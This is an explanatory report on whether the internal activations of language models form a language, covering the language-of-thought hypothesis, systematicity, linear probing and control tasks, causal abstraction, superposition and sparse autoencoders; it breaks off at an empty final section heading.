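# Do the internal representations of AI models form a language that could be translated?

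## What it would mean for a network's activations to be a language

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes which word is likely to come next. It does this entirely through arithmetic on long lists of numbers, so understanding how it arrives at its output requires working out what those lists stand for. Many researchers approach the lists roughly as a linguist would approach an unknown language. They look for words and a grammar, and some have begun to train programs that render the lists in English. Whether the comparison holds is an open question, and the answer depends a good deal on what counts as a language.

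### From a sentence to the next word

Given the unfinished sentence "The capital of France is", a model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. Here each of the five words is one token. For each token, the model looks up a starting vector, which is a list of numbers, in a table. The vectors then go through a series of processing steps called layers. In each layer, an operation called attention brings in information from earlier tokens, so the vector for "is" can reflect both France and capitals. A small network then processes the result further. The layer adds what it has computed to the vector and passes it on.

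An activation is the vector for one token at one layer. GPT-2-XL, a 2019 OpenAI model that is small by present standards, has 48 layers and uses 1,600 numbers per activation, so our five tokens produce 240 activations, or 384,000 numbers. After the last layer, the model compares the activation for "is" with a vector for every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities. "Paris" should be among the most probable tokens. The program picks a token, appends it to the text, and repeats the computation for the next one.

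The 1,600 numbers mean very little individually, so it helps to treat them as the coordinates of a point in a space of 1,600 dimensions. The network may encode a concept along a direction, which is a fixed line in that space. For example, if activations from sentences about France lie further along some line than activations from sentences about Italy, that line may encode France. The linear representation hypothesis generalises this by treating an activation as a weighted sum of such concept directions. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the idea with vectors of two numbers. If "dogs" has the vector [2.0, −0.3] and "jump" has [0.6, 1.8], then the activation for "dogs jump" is their sum, [2.6, 1.5].

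Three techniques come up repeatedly in this report. Steering means adding a vector to an activation to see how the model's behaviour changes. The best-known case dates from 2024, when Templeton and colleagues found a component for the Golden Gate Bridge inside a language model. Strengthening it made the model fixate on the bridge, according to McCoy and colleagues. Patching means copying an activation from one run into another. For example, we could run the model on "The capital of Italy is", save the activation for "Italy" at some layer, and write it over the activation for "France" in our sentence. If the model now answers "Rome", the copied activation carried the identity of the country. The logit lens passes a middle-layer activation straight to the model's output step, skipping the remaining layers. Applied to "is" halfway through the model, it might favour a mix of city names, and a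 few layers later "Paris". Only steering and patching can show that later layers use what an activation holds, because they alter the computation and the logit lens does not.

None of this is enough to make a language, because a language must distinguish "cats chase dogs" from "dogs chase cats." Addition ignores order, so a plain sum of concept vectors would give both sentences the same activation, as McCoy and colleagues point out.

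### The language of thought

William of Ockham worked out the idea that thinking goes on in an inner language in detail around 1323, and the philosopher Jerry Fodor revived it in 1975 in his book *The Language of Thought*. In the modern version, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis*, the mind contains symbols that work like words. A symbol for whales and one for mammals, for example, can combine with others into a mental sentence which means that whales are mammals. On this view, to believe that whales are mammals is to stand in a certain psychological relation to that sentence. The sentence's meaning depends on the meanings of its parts and how they are arranged, a property that philosophers and linguists call compositionality.

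This inner language is different from English. *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* (Porot and Mandelbaum, 2025) compares it to the machine language of a computer or the formal languages of logic. So the question about a language model is whether its activations have a grammar of their own, not whether they contain English words. A model could produce perfect English from activations that have no grammar, or that have one quite unlike English grammar.

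In the 1980s, researchers known as connectionists proposed neural networks as models of the mind. Fodor and Pylyshyn responded in 1988 with *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, which still largely frames the debate. They granted that networks have states that represent things, but denied that connectionist networks had representations with meaningful parts, or processes that respond to those parts. Some people doubt that language models have representations at all. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, defends the view that representations partly drive the models' behaviour, against the view that memorisation and table look-up account for all of it.

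They explain the difference with two imaginary machines, both of which infer A from "A and B". The first machine writes expressions on a tape, and whenever one of the form "P and Q" appears, it writes P. The expression "A and B" contains an "A", and the rule works for any conjunction, including ones that have never appeared on the tape. The second machine is a network with one node labelled "A and B" and another labelled "A", and exciting the first excites the second. The "A and B" node has no "A" inside it. Only a causal link joins the two nodes, and the network would need a separate link to infer C from "C and D".

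The label "A and B" has grammar that the node itself lacks, and swapping all the labels would change nothing the network does. When a researcher today finds a direction in a network and labels it "the girl, as the person loved", the English phrase has a structure that the direction may lack. Fodor and Pylyshyn considered a system with one atomic feature for John as the agent of an action and another for John as the one acted upon. They argued that in such a system these two features are no more related to each other than either is to the feature "has a handle".

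### John loves Mary, Mary loves John

Fodor and Pylyshyn's main argument concerns what they call systematicity. Someone who learned English from an enormous phrase book could know how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat without knowing how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Real speakers are never like this. Anyone who understands "John loves the girl" also understands "the girl loves John", and anyone who can think one of these thoughts can think the other. Fodor and Pylyshyn expected the same of animals. They thought it would be strange to find one that could learn to choose the picture with the square larger than the triangle but could never learn to choose the one with the triangle larger than the square.

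The obvious explanation is that the two thoughts consist of the same parts in a different arrangement. But "John" and "loves" must also contribute approximately the same meaning to both sentences, or understanding one would not help with the other. This fails for idioms, where knowing what "kicked" and "bucket" mean does not help much with "the man kicked the bucket".

The argument is compatible with some networks being systematic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that one can build a network that can represent "John loves Mary" only if it can also represent "Mary loves John", but that one can just as well build a network that can represent one and not the other. The general idea of a network therefore doesn't explain why all the minds we meet are systematic, whereas the idea of recombinable parts does. If a network turns out to have recombinable parts, then on this argument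 it is a new way of building a symbol system rather than an alternative to one.

Some critics replied that human thought is less systematic than this argument assumes, and others were willing to treat networks as the hardware of a symbol system. The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky answered that a vector can encode the parts of a structure and their positions without containing the parts side by side. Researchers still debate which of these replies fits language models, partly because these models handle "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John" without visible trouble.

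Vegner, de Souza and colleagues (2025) argue in *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* that this competence does not settle the matter, because the 1988 argument was about representations and most tests measure behaviour. They use three levels of systematicity that Robert Hadley distinguished in 1994. A weakly systematic learner can handle new combinations of familiar words if it has seen each word in the same grammatical position before. A quasi-systematic learner can also do this for sentences with embedded clauses. A strongly systematic learner can handle words in positions where they never occurred in training, which Hadley thought was closest to what people do.

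Tests of systematicity often measure a weaker form than their designers intended. In SCAN, a well-known benchmark from 2018, a network must turn commands such as "jump opposite left and walk thrice" into sequences of actions. In one version, the experimenters hold back up to 99 per cent of the data at random. Even with 98 per cent held back, each test command without an "and" still appears in the training data eight times on average, usually as part of a longer command. Vegner and colleagues suspect that this version tests only weak systematicity. It is even harder to tell which combinations are new to a model trained on much of the internet, which is a good reason to look at the activations themselves.

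### Six properties

Structure alone does not make something a language, since pictures and maps have structure too. *The Best Game in Town* (Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum, 2022) therefore lists six more specific properties of a language of thought.

One property of a language is that it has discrete constituents, parts that one can remove without disturbing the rest. One can delete "square" from "That is a pink square object" and keep "pink". A picture of a pink square does not allow this, because the patch that shows the colour also shows the shape. A comparable test for a network would be to subtract one concept from an activation and see whether the others remain unchanged.

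Role-filler independence means that a representation has roles as well as symbols to fill them, and that each stays the same when combined differently. In "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John", the role of the one who loves is the same whoever fills it, and "John" is the same symbol in either role. An unordered collection of concepts would have discrete constituents but no roles. Predicate-argument structure is more specific, because applying a predicate to an argument must yield something true or false, as "pigs fly" is false. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues insist that this structure must be in the representation itself. Even a very simple network can have a single node that stands for the fact that John smokes, with no part for John and no part for smoking.

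Logical operators are symbols such as "not", "or" and "if". They let a system infer "B" from "A or B" and "not A", whatever A and B are. It is hard to tell from behaviour whether a system has them, because other mechanisms can produce similar results. Porot and Mandelbaum give the example of a picture of a park without rabbits, which can convey much of what "there is no rabbit in the park" does but contains no "not". *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (2025) reports four experiments on how language models learn such rules. The language models fitted human learning better than symbolic models with built-in logical primitives, and the paper concludes that certain models may well possess logical concepts. The same caution applies to this evidence, since it is behavioural and does not identify anything in an activation that works as "not".

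The fifth property, inferential promiscuity, means that representations feed automatically into inferences because of their form. For example, someone who thinks they should stop at the store when the coffee runs out, and notices that it has, concludes without effort that they should stop at the store. *How LLMs Might Think* (2026) considers the view that even a model with fully sentence-like representations would not be reasoning unless the structure of those representations caused the steps from one to the next.

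Finally, the symbols in a language can have abstract content. A symbol can stand for bottles without implying any shape or colour, or for justice, which does not look like anything.

Quilty-Dunn and colleagues call the six properties "(somewhat) independent axes". They expect a system that has one to be more likely to have the others, but a system can have some and lack others. Lupyan (2023), in *Is language-of-thought the best game in the town we live?*, argues that even human thought fits three of them badly: discrete constituents, role-filler independence and logical operators. If he is right, a network that falls short on those three might still be about as language-like as human thought is.

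Work on language models has so far reached conflicting conclusions. *How LLMs Might Think* cites work from 2023 and 2024 which suggested that transformers, the networks behind current language models, do not bind variables to values and are compositional only to a limited degree. Later in 2026, McCoy and colleagues reported symbolic structure in the activations of seven large language models. *Language and Thought* (2025) takes the success of such models as proof that a system can learn to reason in a natural language "without first possessing" a language of thought. A network does begin without an inner language, because its training starts from random numbers, but that leaves open whether training produces one.

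### Thermometers and maps

A network could fail all six tests and still contain a lot of information. The height of the mercury in a thermometer rises and falls with the temperature, so anyone can read the temperature from it. But the height has no subject or predicate, and no height means "not 20 degrees" or "if it freezes, the road will be icy".

Maps come closer to language. A map has recurring parts, such as the symbol for a church, and what it shows depends on those parts and their arrangement. Maps are therefore compositional, which is why Quilty-Dunn and colleagues hold that compositionality alone does not make a language of thought. Moving a tree symbol changes its distance from everything else on the map, whereas a sentence can report that one tree has moved without mentioning the rest. Some philosophers contend that maps contain predicates, but logical operators are a bigger obstacle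 to treating maps as a language. The negation of a map is not a map, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, and neither is "this map or that one".

Most defenders of the language of thought, including Fodor, accept that a mind can use several formats side by side. There is no reason to expect a network to be more uniform. It could represent a quantity with a level that rises and falls with it, as a thermometer does, and the subject of a sentence with a symbol, perhaps in the same activation.

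### Four questions in one

Whether activations form a translatable language is therefore several questions in one. Are there stable units, as a language has words? If so, do they combine by rule, so that their order and role affect the meaning? Does a unit mean the same thing across contexts, and does it have a counterpart in other models? Can the result be put into English?

These questions are independent of one another. A sum of concept vectors has units but no grammar. A system might combine its parts by strict rules and still let each part's contribution depend on its neighbours, so that "green" meant something different beside "apple" than beside "pen". A unit could keep its meaning in every sentence that one model processes and correspond to nothing in the next model. Whether activations can be translated into English is also a separate question. A thermometer has neither words nor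 grammar, but "it is 21 degrees" translates its reading well. A network with a perfect grammar, on the other hand, might have units for which English has no words. Even where English has the words, a true description of an activation, such as "this encodes a European country", may fall well short of a translation.

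## What a probe shows when it finds a concept

The search for stable units often starts with a probe, a small classifier that researchers train to read a chosen property from a model's activations. The simplest kind is the linear probe, which can only separate activations with a straight boundary. A probe's success does not by itself establish that the model represents the property, and researchers have proposed several further tests.

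### Fitting a probe

Suppose we want to know whether a model's activations distinguish singular from plural subjects. We run the model on many openings such as "The key next to the counter" and "The keys next to the counter", and save the activation for the last word at one layer. We label each activation "singular" or "plural" and train a probe to predict the label from the activation, without changing the model.

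A linear probe has a list of weights w, one for each number in the activation, and one extra number b. To score an activation h, the probe multiplies each number in h by its weight, adds up the products, and adds b, which gives w·h + b. We can let a positive score mean plural and a negative score mean singular.

In a small example, each activation has only two numbers. Two plural openings give [2, 0] and [4, 2], and two singular ones give [1, 1] and [3, 3]. No cutoff on either number alone separates plural from singular, because their values alternate in both positions. Training starts with all weights at zero. The first correction moves w towards the sum of the plural activations, [6, 2], and away from the sum of the singular ones, [4, 4], so w moves along the difference, [2, −2]. We can stop at [1, −1], where the plural openings score 2 and the singular ones 0. Setting b to −1 puts the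 boundary halfway between them, with scores of 1 and −1.

A new opening with the activation [5, 3.5] scores 5 − 3.5 − 1 = 0.5, so the probe classifies it as plural. Only new examples like this are a fair test, because a probe with 1,600 weights can fit almost any labelling of a few hundred activations, including a random one.

### Concepts as directions

The example works because each plural activation equals a singular one plus [1, −1], which is the direction for "plural". The remaining variation lies along [1, 1] and might encode something else, such as how formal the sentence is. Moving along [1, 1] doesn't change the probe's score, because the two weights cancel out, so the probe measures number and not formality.

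The linear representation hypothesis holds that models represent concepts as directions in their activations. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks. On their account, how far an activation extends along a concept's direction approximately measures how strongly the concept is present, and adding or subtracting the direction changes the model's behaviour accordingly. In the strong version, this holds for every concept, so that h ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + …, where h is the activation, each φ is a concept's direction and each α is its strength. In the weak version, it holds only for some concepts. Barez and colleagues find support for the weak version and substantial evidence against the strong one, and they treat the hypothesis as a useful approximation that holds in some settings.

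A linear probe relies on the first part of the hypothesis and does not test the second. If the first part is false, the probe can miss information that is present. Imagine that plural openings gave [0, 0] and [2, 2], and singular ones [0, 2] and [2, 0]. The rule "plural if the two numbers are equal" would always be correct, but no straight line separates the two groups. A low score from a linear probe is therefore weak evidence that a concept is absent. A probe with an extra layer of non-linear units between input and output could learn the rule, but its flexibility causes a different problem.

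### What the probe contributes

If an activation preserves everything about the input, a flexible enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from it. For example, if activations only identified each word, a probe could learn which words are nouns and label them accurately, but that knowledge would be in the probe.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They trained probes on the language model ELMo to assign each word one of 45 parts of speech. They then built a control task by giving every word in the vocabulary a random label from the same 45, which the word kept in every sentence. A probe can learn such labels only by memorising them word by word. Hewitt and Liang defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

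A linear probe got 97.2 per cent of the real labels right and 71.2 per cent of the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one extra layer scored 97.3 and 92.8 per cent, so its selectivity was only 4.5. The two probes did about equally well on the real labels, but the more flexible one did almost as well on the random labels, so its success is much weaker evidence about ELMo. In a second task, where the probe had to find the word on which each word grammatically depends, the flexible probe learned the random rule slightly better than the real one (93.0 against 92.3 per cent). Hewitt and Liang then shrank the extra layer from 1,000 units to 10. For parts of speech, this raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered accuracy by a tenth of a point.

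Selectivity can also change which layer seems to represent parts of speech better. Linear probes identified parts of speech slightly more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent), but they were more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). This is probably because the first layer makes it easier to tell which word is present, which helps a probe memorise.

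Pimentel and colleagues, in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020), objected that the random labels in control tasks do not behave like language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence, but in a control task it always has the same label, so the best possible model for the task just memorises each word's label. Voita and Titov proposed an alternative in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020). Their measure includes the complexity of the probe as well as its accuracy, so a property counts as more strongly encoded if a simpler probe can extract it.

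Researchers still use control tasks with newer models, and now adapt them to test for the shortcut they suspect a probe is using. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict whether patching in an activation from a model's written-out reasoning will succeed. Patches from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting the position. To test for this, one control shuffles the labels among activations from the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control, so they detect something besides position. The average margin was 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

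### From readable to used

Even a highly selective probe shows only that the information is present. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) adopt three conditions for saying that part of a system represents a property. The part must carry information about the property, the system must use that information to perform its task, and the part must be able to misrepresent the property. The third condition distinguishes representing a property from merely varying with it. If a model wrongly continues "The key to the cabinets" with "are", we would expect a direction that represents the subject's number to indicate a plural subject.

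Probing accuracy bears on the first condition. The second calls for an intervention, and the most direct one is to erase what the probe reads. Elazar and colleagues introduced this test in 2021 as "amnesic probing". In its simplest form, as Barez and colleagues present it, one subtracts from the activation its component along the probe's weights:

h′ = h − (h·w / w·w) w

In our example, the plural activation [4, 2] has h·w = 2 and w·w = 2, so we subtract [1, −1] once and get [3, 3]. One of the singular openings already has this activation, and the operation leaves it unchanged. Later layers therefore can't use this activation to tell the two openings apart. If the model relied on the direction, it should start to confuse "is" and "are". We can also add [1, −1] to [3, 3], which should make the model continue a singular subject with "are". Both changes should leave the model's other abilities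 intact.

If erasing the direction a probe found leaves the model's behaviour unchanged, that does not prove the model never used the direction. The model may hold a second copy of the information elsewhere or reach the same answer by another route. Erasure can also be imperfect and damage other concepts, in which case a change in behaviour is weaker evidence that the model used the direction.

A probe can find a concept that the model never uses. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, imagine copying a language model and adding one unit that records the gender of the subject, −1 for masculine and +1 for feminine, with no connections to later parts of the model. A probe would read gender from that unit perfectly, but the copy would behave exactly like the original.

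The same example shows how a shift can mislead. The first coordinate is now the idle gender value, and the second is a working value for grammatical number, where a negative value leads to "is" and a positive one to "are". "The man next to the counter" is [−1, −0.5], and "The woman next to the counter" is [1, −0.5]. Patching from the woman's activation into the man's along only the diagonal [1, 1] adds [1, 1], the difference between the two activations along that diagonal. The man's activation becomes [0, 0.5], and the model continues with "are". The patch has turned a difference in the idle value into a change in the working one, so gender appears to control the verb when it doesn't.

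Sutter and colleagues found the same thing in a real model doing addition. Adding 27 and 64 requires carrying a 1 from the ones column, whereas adding 18 and 11 does not. A benchmark for interpretability methods had proposed a "carry" variable as a plausible part of how language models add. Using Llama 3.1 8B, the researchers trained a search procedure to find a part of the activation that would work as this variable when patched. Patching "no carry" into the sum of 27 and 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81, and for many sums the patches had the expected effect. But the procedure had combined two unrelated directions. One separated sums with a carry from sums without, and the other, at right angles to it, moved the answer up or down by ten. When the researchers erased both, the model still got 98.8 per cent of its sums right, compared with 99.1 per cent before. Erasing random pairs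 of directions left it at 99.12 per cent on average. Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that the model might have compensated for the loss, but the result is strong evidence that it does not use this "carry" to add.

A model may also make only partial use of a concept that a probe finds. Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, studied GPT-2 small on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", which should end with "Mary". Some components of a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as sums of learned components, responded strongly to single names. Erasing one reduced the model's preference for the right name by 0.7, from an average of 3.73. With fifteen erased together, the model still gave the correct answer 98 per cent of the time. The more exclusively a component responded to its name, the less effect it tended to have, with a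 correlation of −0.56. This is one author's experiment on a small model from 2019, so the numbers may not hold for other models, but the result is a reason for caution about choosing components by how selectively they respond.

### A map that can find anything

Beyond showing that a model uses a concept, researchers often want to show that it follows a particular procedure, such as "work out which name occurs twice, then give the other one". Causal abstraction tests this by intervening on both the procedure and the network. Researchers replace a variable in the procedure with its value for another input, do the same to the part of the network thought to match it, and check whether the outputs agree. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of cases in which they do.

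Choosing what to patch requires a map from activations to the procedure's variables. The map first converts each activation reversibly into an equally long list of new numbers, then assigns some of those numbers to each variable. If the map can only rotate the space, variables correspond to directions or groups of directions, as the linear representation hypothesis suggests. But the definition of causal abstraction doesn't limit the map to rotations, and an earlier paper led by Sutter examines what happens without that restriction.

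Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that some map will then match any network perfectly to any procedure, under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs form a countable set, as all finite texts do.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer.
- In every layer, each possible output has some activation that would produce it.
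- The network is large enough, and its steps suitably ordered, for the procedure's variables to fit into it.
- The network and the procedure give the same answers on the task.

The result depends heavily on the second assumption. If every input leaves a unique trace, an unrestricted map can in effect identify the input, look up what the procedure would do after the intervention, and choose an activation that leads to that output. The third assumption guarantees that such an activation exists. The paper gives reasons to think these conditions roughly hold for real models, but notes that the second and third can fail.

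Their experiments suggest that the problem also arises in practice. They used Pythia models, small language models with saved copies from many stages of training, and unfinished sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The procedure had one variable, the order of the names. With a reversible eight-layer network as the map, the largest model matched the procedure nearly perfectly throughout training, even at the start, when its weights were still random. It only began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. The researchers could also match the two smallest models to the procedure, though these never learned the task. A network with random weights has not learned any procedure for finding the right name, so the map must have supplied it.

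A rotation, by contrast, came close to a perfect match only when training was complete, roughly in step with the model's own ability. This makes linear maps seem more trustworthy, but Sutter and colleagues say they cannot formally justify this intuition. Their dilemma is that a linear map may miss information that a model stores in another form, while an unrestricted map finds whatever procedure researchers look for.

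Geiger and colleagues connect the theorem to an older philosophical debate. Hilary Putnam in 1988 and John Searle in 1992 argued that, on a loose enough definition, almost any physical system carries out almost any computation. Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem and even grant that the network implements the procedure in a minimal sense, because the map does give control over the outputs. But they deny that every such claim explains something. We usually want an explanation to predict what happens with new inputs as well as account for the behaviour we have already observed. If a child can tell whether two shapes match in the same way as two faces, and we say that the child compares relations, we expect the child to do the same with arrows. A map can support such predictions only if it follows the way the system works, and limiting which maps are allowed is one way to ensure this.

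The 2025 experiments provide some evidence for the reply. The flexible map failed on names that were not in its training data, as one would expect if it had memorised cases instead of finding a variable in the model. But requiring the map to be linear is not a strict enough limit. The spurious "carry" came from a map that rotated the activations and then applied a linear transformation to just two of the resulting numbers. Sutter and colleagues prove in *Parasite Features* that even rotations can produce such results under stricter conditions.

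Claims about what a direction means therefore need testing on new material as well as by erasure, and the tests must measure both what a probe reads from the direction and how the direction affects the model's output. When Munigety reworded the GPT-2 prompts, the components could still respond to the right names, but their influence on the answer fell substantially. A probe could still identify the concept correctly in sentences where the direction no longer has much effect on the output.

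## Whether activations are built from a fixed set of units

A probe can only test for a concept that a researcher has already thought of. If activations have a vocabulary, we would want a list of all the units a model uses, including ones nobody would think to look for. We would also want evidence that the model actually uses the listed units and that they aren't artifacts of the method used to find them.

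### More concepts than dimensions

Neurons are the obvious candidates for units. Each layer contains a small network of neurons, and each neuron computes a single number and adds a fixed vector to the activation in proportion to that number. GPT-2-XL has 6,400 neurons in each of its 48 layers. Anthropic (2023) explained that its researchers had stopped treating neurons as the natural unit because many respond to mixtures of seemingly unrelated inputs. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. The standard example was a neuron in the image model InceptionV1 that responded to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars.

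The leading explanation was superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a linear overlay of concepts. The activation is still a weighted sum of directions, as in the linear representation hypothesis, but there are too many directions for them all to be at right angles.

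Suppose a model has two numbers per activation and needs to store three concepts: cats, cars and taxes. If we spread their directions evenly around the plane, 120 degrees apart, we get:

- cats: [1, 0]
- cars: [−0.5, 0.87]
- taxes: [−0.5, −0.87]

The cosine of two directions measures how closely they align. It is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. For directions of length one, it is the same sum of products that a linear probe computes. For cats and cars this gives 1 × (−0.5) + 0 × 0.87 = −0.5, and the other two pairs give the same result.

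A text about cats alone produces the activation [1, 0]. If we score each concept by taking the dot product of the activation and the concept's direction, cats score 1, but cars and taxes each score −0.5 instead of 0. These false readings are called interference. The model can remove them here by treating every negative score as zero. A text about cats and cars produces [0.5, 0.87], and both concepts score 0.5. We can still tell which concepts are present, but they seem half as strong as they are. If the text is about all three, the directions cancel out and the activation is [0, 0], the same as for a text about none of them.

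Superposition therefore works only if few of the concepts occur at once, a condition known as sparsity. It also works much better in spaces with more dimensions. Two random directions in 1,600 dimensions typically have a cosine of about ±0.025, so each concept barely affects the reading of any other. A model with 1,600 numbers per activation could store far more than 1,600 concepts this way.

### Learning the dictionary

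To recover the concepts, we have to find their directions and work out which ones are present in each activation. The second task is ambiguous even if we know the directions. The activation [0.5, 0.87] is the sum of one part cats and one part cars, but also of two parts cats, two parts cars and one part taxes, since equal amounts of all three cancel out. If concepts are sparse, the first answer is more plausible because it uses fewer concepts. This preference comes from research on sparse coding, which Barez and colleagues trace to the 1990s.

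A sparse autoencoder applies it to activations. It first converts an activation h into a long list of strengths f, with one entry for each item in a dictionary, and then tries to rebuild the activation from that list:

f = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec f + b_dec

The function σ keeps most of the strengths at zero, in the simplest version by replacing negative values with zero. Each column of W_dec is one direction in the dictionary, so the reconstruction ĥ is a weighted sum of directions plus a constant. All the weights start out random, and training adjusts them to minimise

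‖h − ĥ‖² + λ S(f)

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is a penalty for using too much of the dictionary, weighted by λ. If S adds up the strengths, the penalty in our example is 2λ for "cats plus cars" and 5λ for the alternative, while both reconstruct the activation perfectly. Another popular version, TopK, keeps a fixed number of the strongest entries and sets the rest to zero.

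This procedure does not specify what each entry, or feature, represents. Afterwards, a person or another language model labels each feature by describing what the texts on which it is most active have in common. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested such descriptions on 100 passages that activated a feature and 100 that did not. A description scores well if it separates the two groups, even if it does not capture how the model uses the feature.

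Early results were encouraging. In 2023, Anthropic's researchers decomposed a layer of 512 neurons in a very small language model into more than 4,000 features, including ones for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* describes another that represented God and responded most strongly to a sentence from the ancient historian Josephus. In 2024, Anthropic applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a full-scale commercial model, and found the Golden Gate Bridge feature. Steering with it showed that at least some features affect what a model writes.

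The features looked less precise on closer inspection. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, a 2026 commentary, notes that a supposed "God" feature might respond to any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, and sometimes to text with no logical connection to God. Different teams also produced different maps of the same model.

### Same data, different features

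Paulo and Belrose measured how much of this disagreement comes from chance alone. They trained two sparse autoencoders on the same layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model, using the same eight billion tokens in the same order. Each autoencoder had 32,768 features. The two differed only in the random seed, which determines the initial weights.

The features of a dictionary have no natural order, so the researchers used an algorithm to match the features of the two dictionaries one to one, making the pairs as similar as possible overall. They did this twice, once with the weights that detect each feature and once with the directions that rebuild the activation. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. Only 42 per cent of the features were shared. The figure was 30 per cent with dictionaries of about 131,000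 features for Llama 3 8B, a larger model.

The shared features can match very closely. In one pair, both features responded to adverbs such as "often", and their alignment was 0.97. Another pair had an alignment of only 0.10. One of its features responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and the other responded to characters inside longer words. The description of the Supreme Court feature scored 0.865 out of 1, well above the average of 0.72, so the feature was intelligible even though it had no counterpart in the other run.

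The researchers then trained seven more dictionaries on the Pythia model. On average, about 35 per cent of the features in any one of the nine had no match in the other eight. This proportion fell slowly as they added dictionaries, and the best-fitting curve levelled off above zero. Features shared by more dictionaries tended to have better descriptions, so the overlap is probably more than a coincidence of geometry. Paulo and Belrose nevertheless concluded that a sparse autoencoder usefully divides up the space of activations but does not give a complete list of the features the model uses. Its training objective has many solutions, and the seed influences which one it reaches.

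One reply is that agreement between runs depends on the type of autoencoder. Earlier studies of GPT-2 found that two runs shared more than 90 per cent of their features. Those studies used smaller dictionaries and penalised the sum of the feature strengths, while Paulo and Belrose mostly used TopK autoencoders. When they tried the older design, it was more consistent. Longer training also increased the overlap, whereas larger dictionaries and more active features per token reduced it.

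Researchers can also build consistency into the method. Marks and colleagues found in 2024 that TopK autoencoders improved when they trained two of them together and forced their features to align. To get stable dictionaries for large vision models, Fel and colleagues proposed an "archetypal" sparse autoencoder in 2025 that can learn only directions that are mixtures of real data points. But *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) warns that an autoencoder that performs well may not learn the same features again when retrained.

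Consistency is necessary for a fixed vocabulary, but training runs can agree perfectly just because they start from the same seed. One study found matching features in neighbouring layers of Google's Gemma 2 models. Paulo and Belrose later learned from the team behind the autoencoders that all of them had started from the same seed, which probably contributed to the matches. Agreement between runs is therefore better evidence about the model when nothing in the training forces the runs to agree.

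### How many words for a blue square

Researchers who train a sparse autoencoder also have to choose the dictionary's size. In a larger dictionary, one broad feature often becomes several narrower ones, which is called feature splitting. For example, in 2023 Anthropic researchers found a feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as text. In a larger dictionary, it split into separate features for letters, digits and base64 that encodes ordinary text.

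Splitting need not be a problem if the larger dictionary only adds detail, as a botanist's vocabulary does when it replaces "tree" with "oak" and "birch". In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether larger dictionaries do only that. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit divides into smaller ones). They compared eight dictionaries for one layer of GPT-2 small, ranging from 768 to 98,304 features, and two for the larger Gemma 2 2B, with 16,384 and 32,768 features.

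Their first method, stitching, moves features from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. If the reconstruction improves, the new feature carries information that the smaller dictionary lacked. If it gets worse, the stitched dictionary counts something twice, and the researchers remove the similar features that were already there. When they stitched features from a dictionary of 1,536 into one of 768, those with no close relative in the smaller dictionary tended to improve the reconstruction. The smaller dictionary was therefore incomplete as well as coarse. It is unclear how large a complete dictionary would have to be. *The Beauty of Something Grown* quotes Chris Olah of Anthropic suggesting that much of what is inside a network may be "effectively unobservable dark matter".

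Stitching also revealed features in larger dictionaries that resembled several features in a smaller one. Leask and colleagues explain this with the example of a network that represents three colours and three shapes. Six features are enough, and a blue square activates two, "blue" and "square". A larger dictionary may have nine features, one for each combination, so that a blue square activates only one. The penalty is lower with nine because fewer features are active at a time, even though the network may keep colour and shape separate.

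Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second sparse autoencoder on the directions in the first one's dictionary. It split a feature for Einstein into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". Many of the parts resembled features from smaller dictionaries. The researchers conclude that training larger dictionaries is unlikely to yield canonical units, and recommend choosing whichever size suits the task.

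The Einstein result is good evidence that the dictionary entry is not the smallest unit available. It is weaker evidence that the model assembles Einstein from those parts, because the second autoencoder, like the first, is trained to favor sparse sums. The directions for Einstein and "scientist" might overlap simply because both make words about physics more likely. To test this, researchers would have to remove the "scientist" part from an activation and see whether the model still treats the person as Einstein, but without his profession.

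### A dictionary for an untrained network

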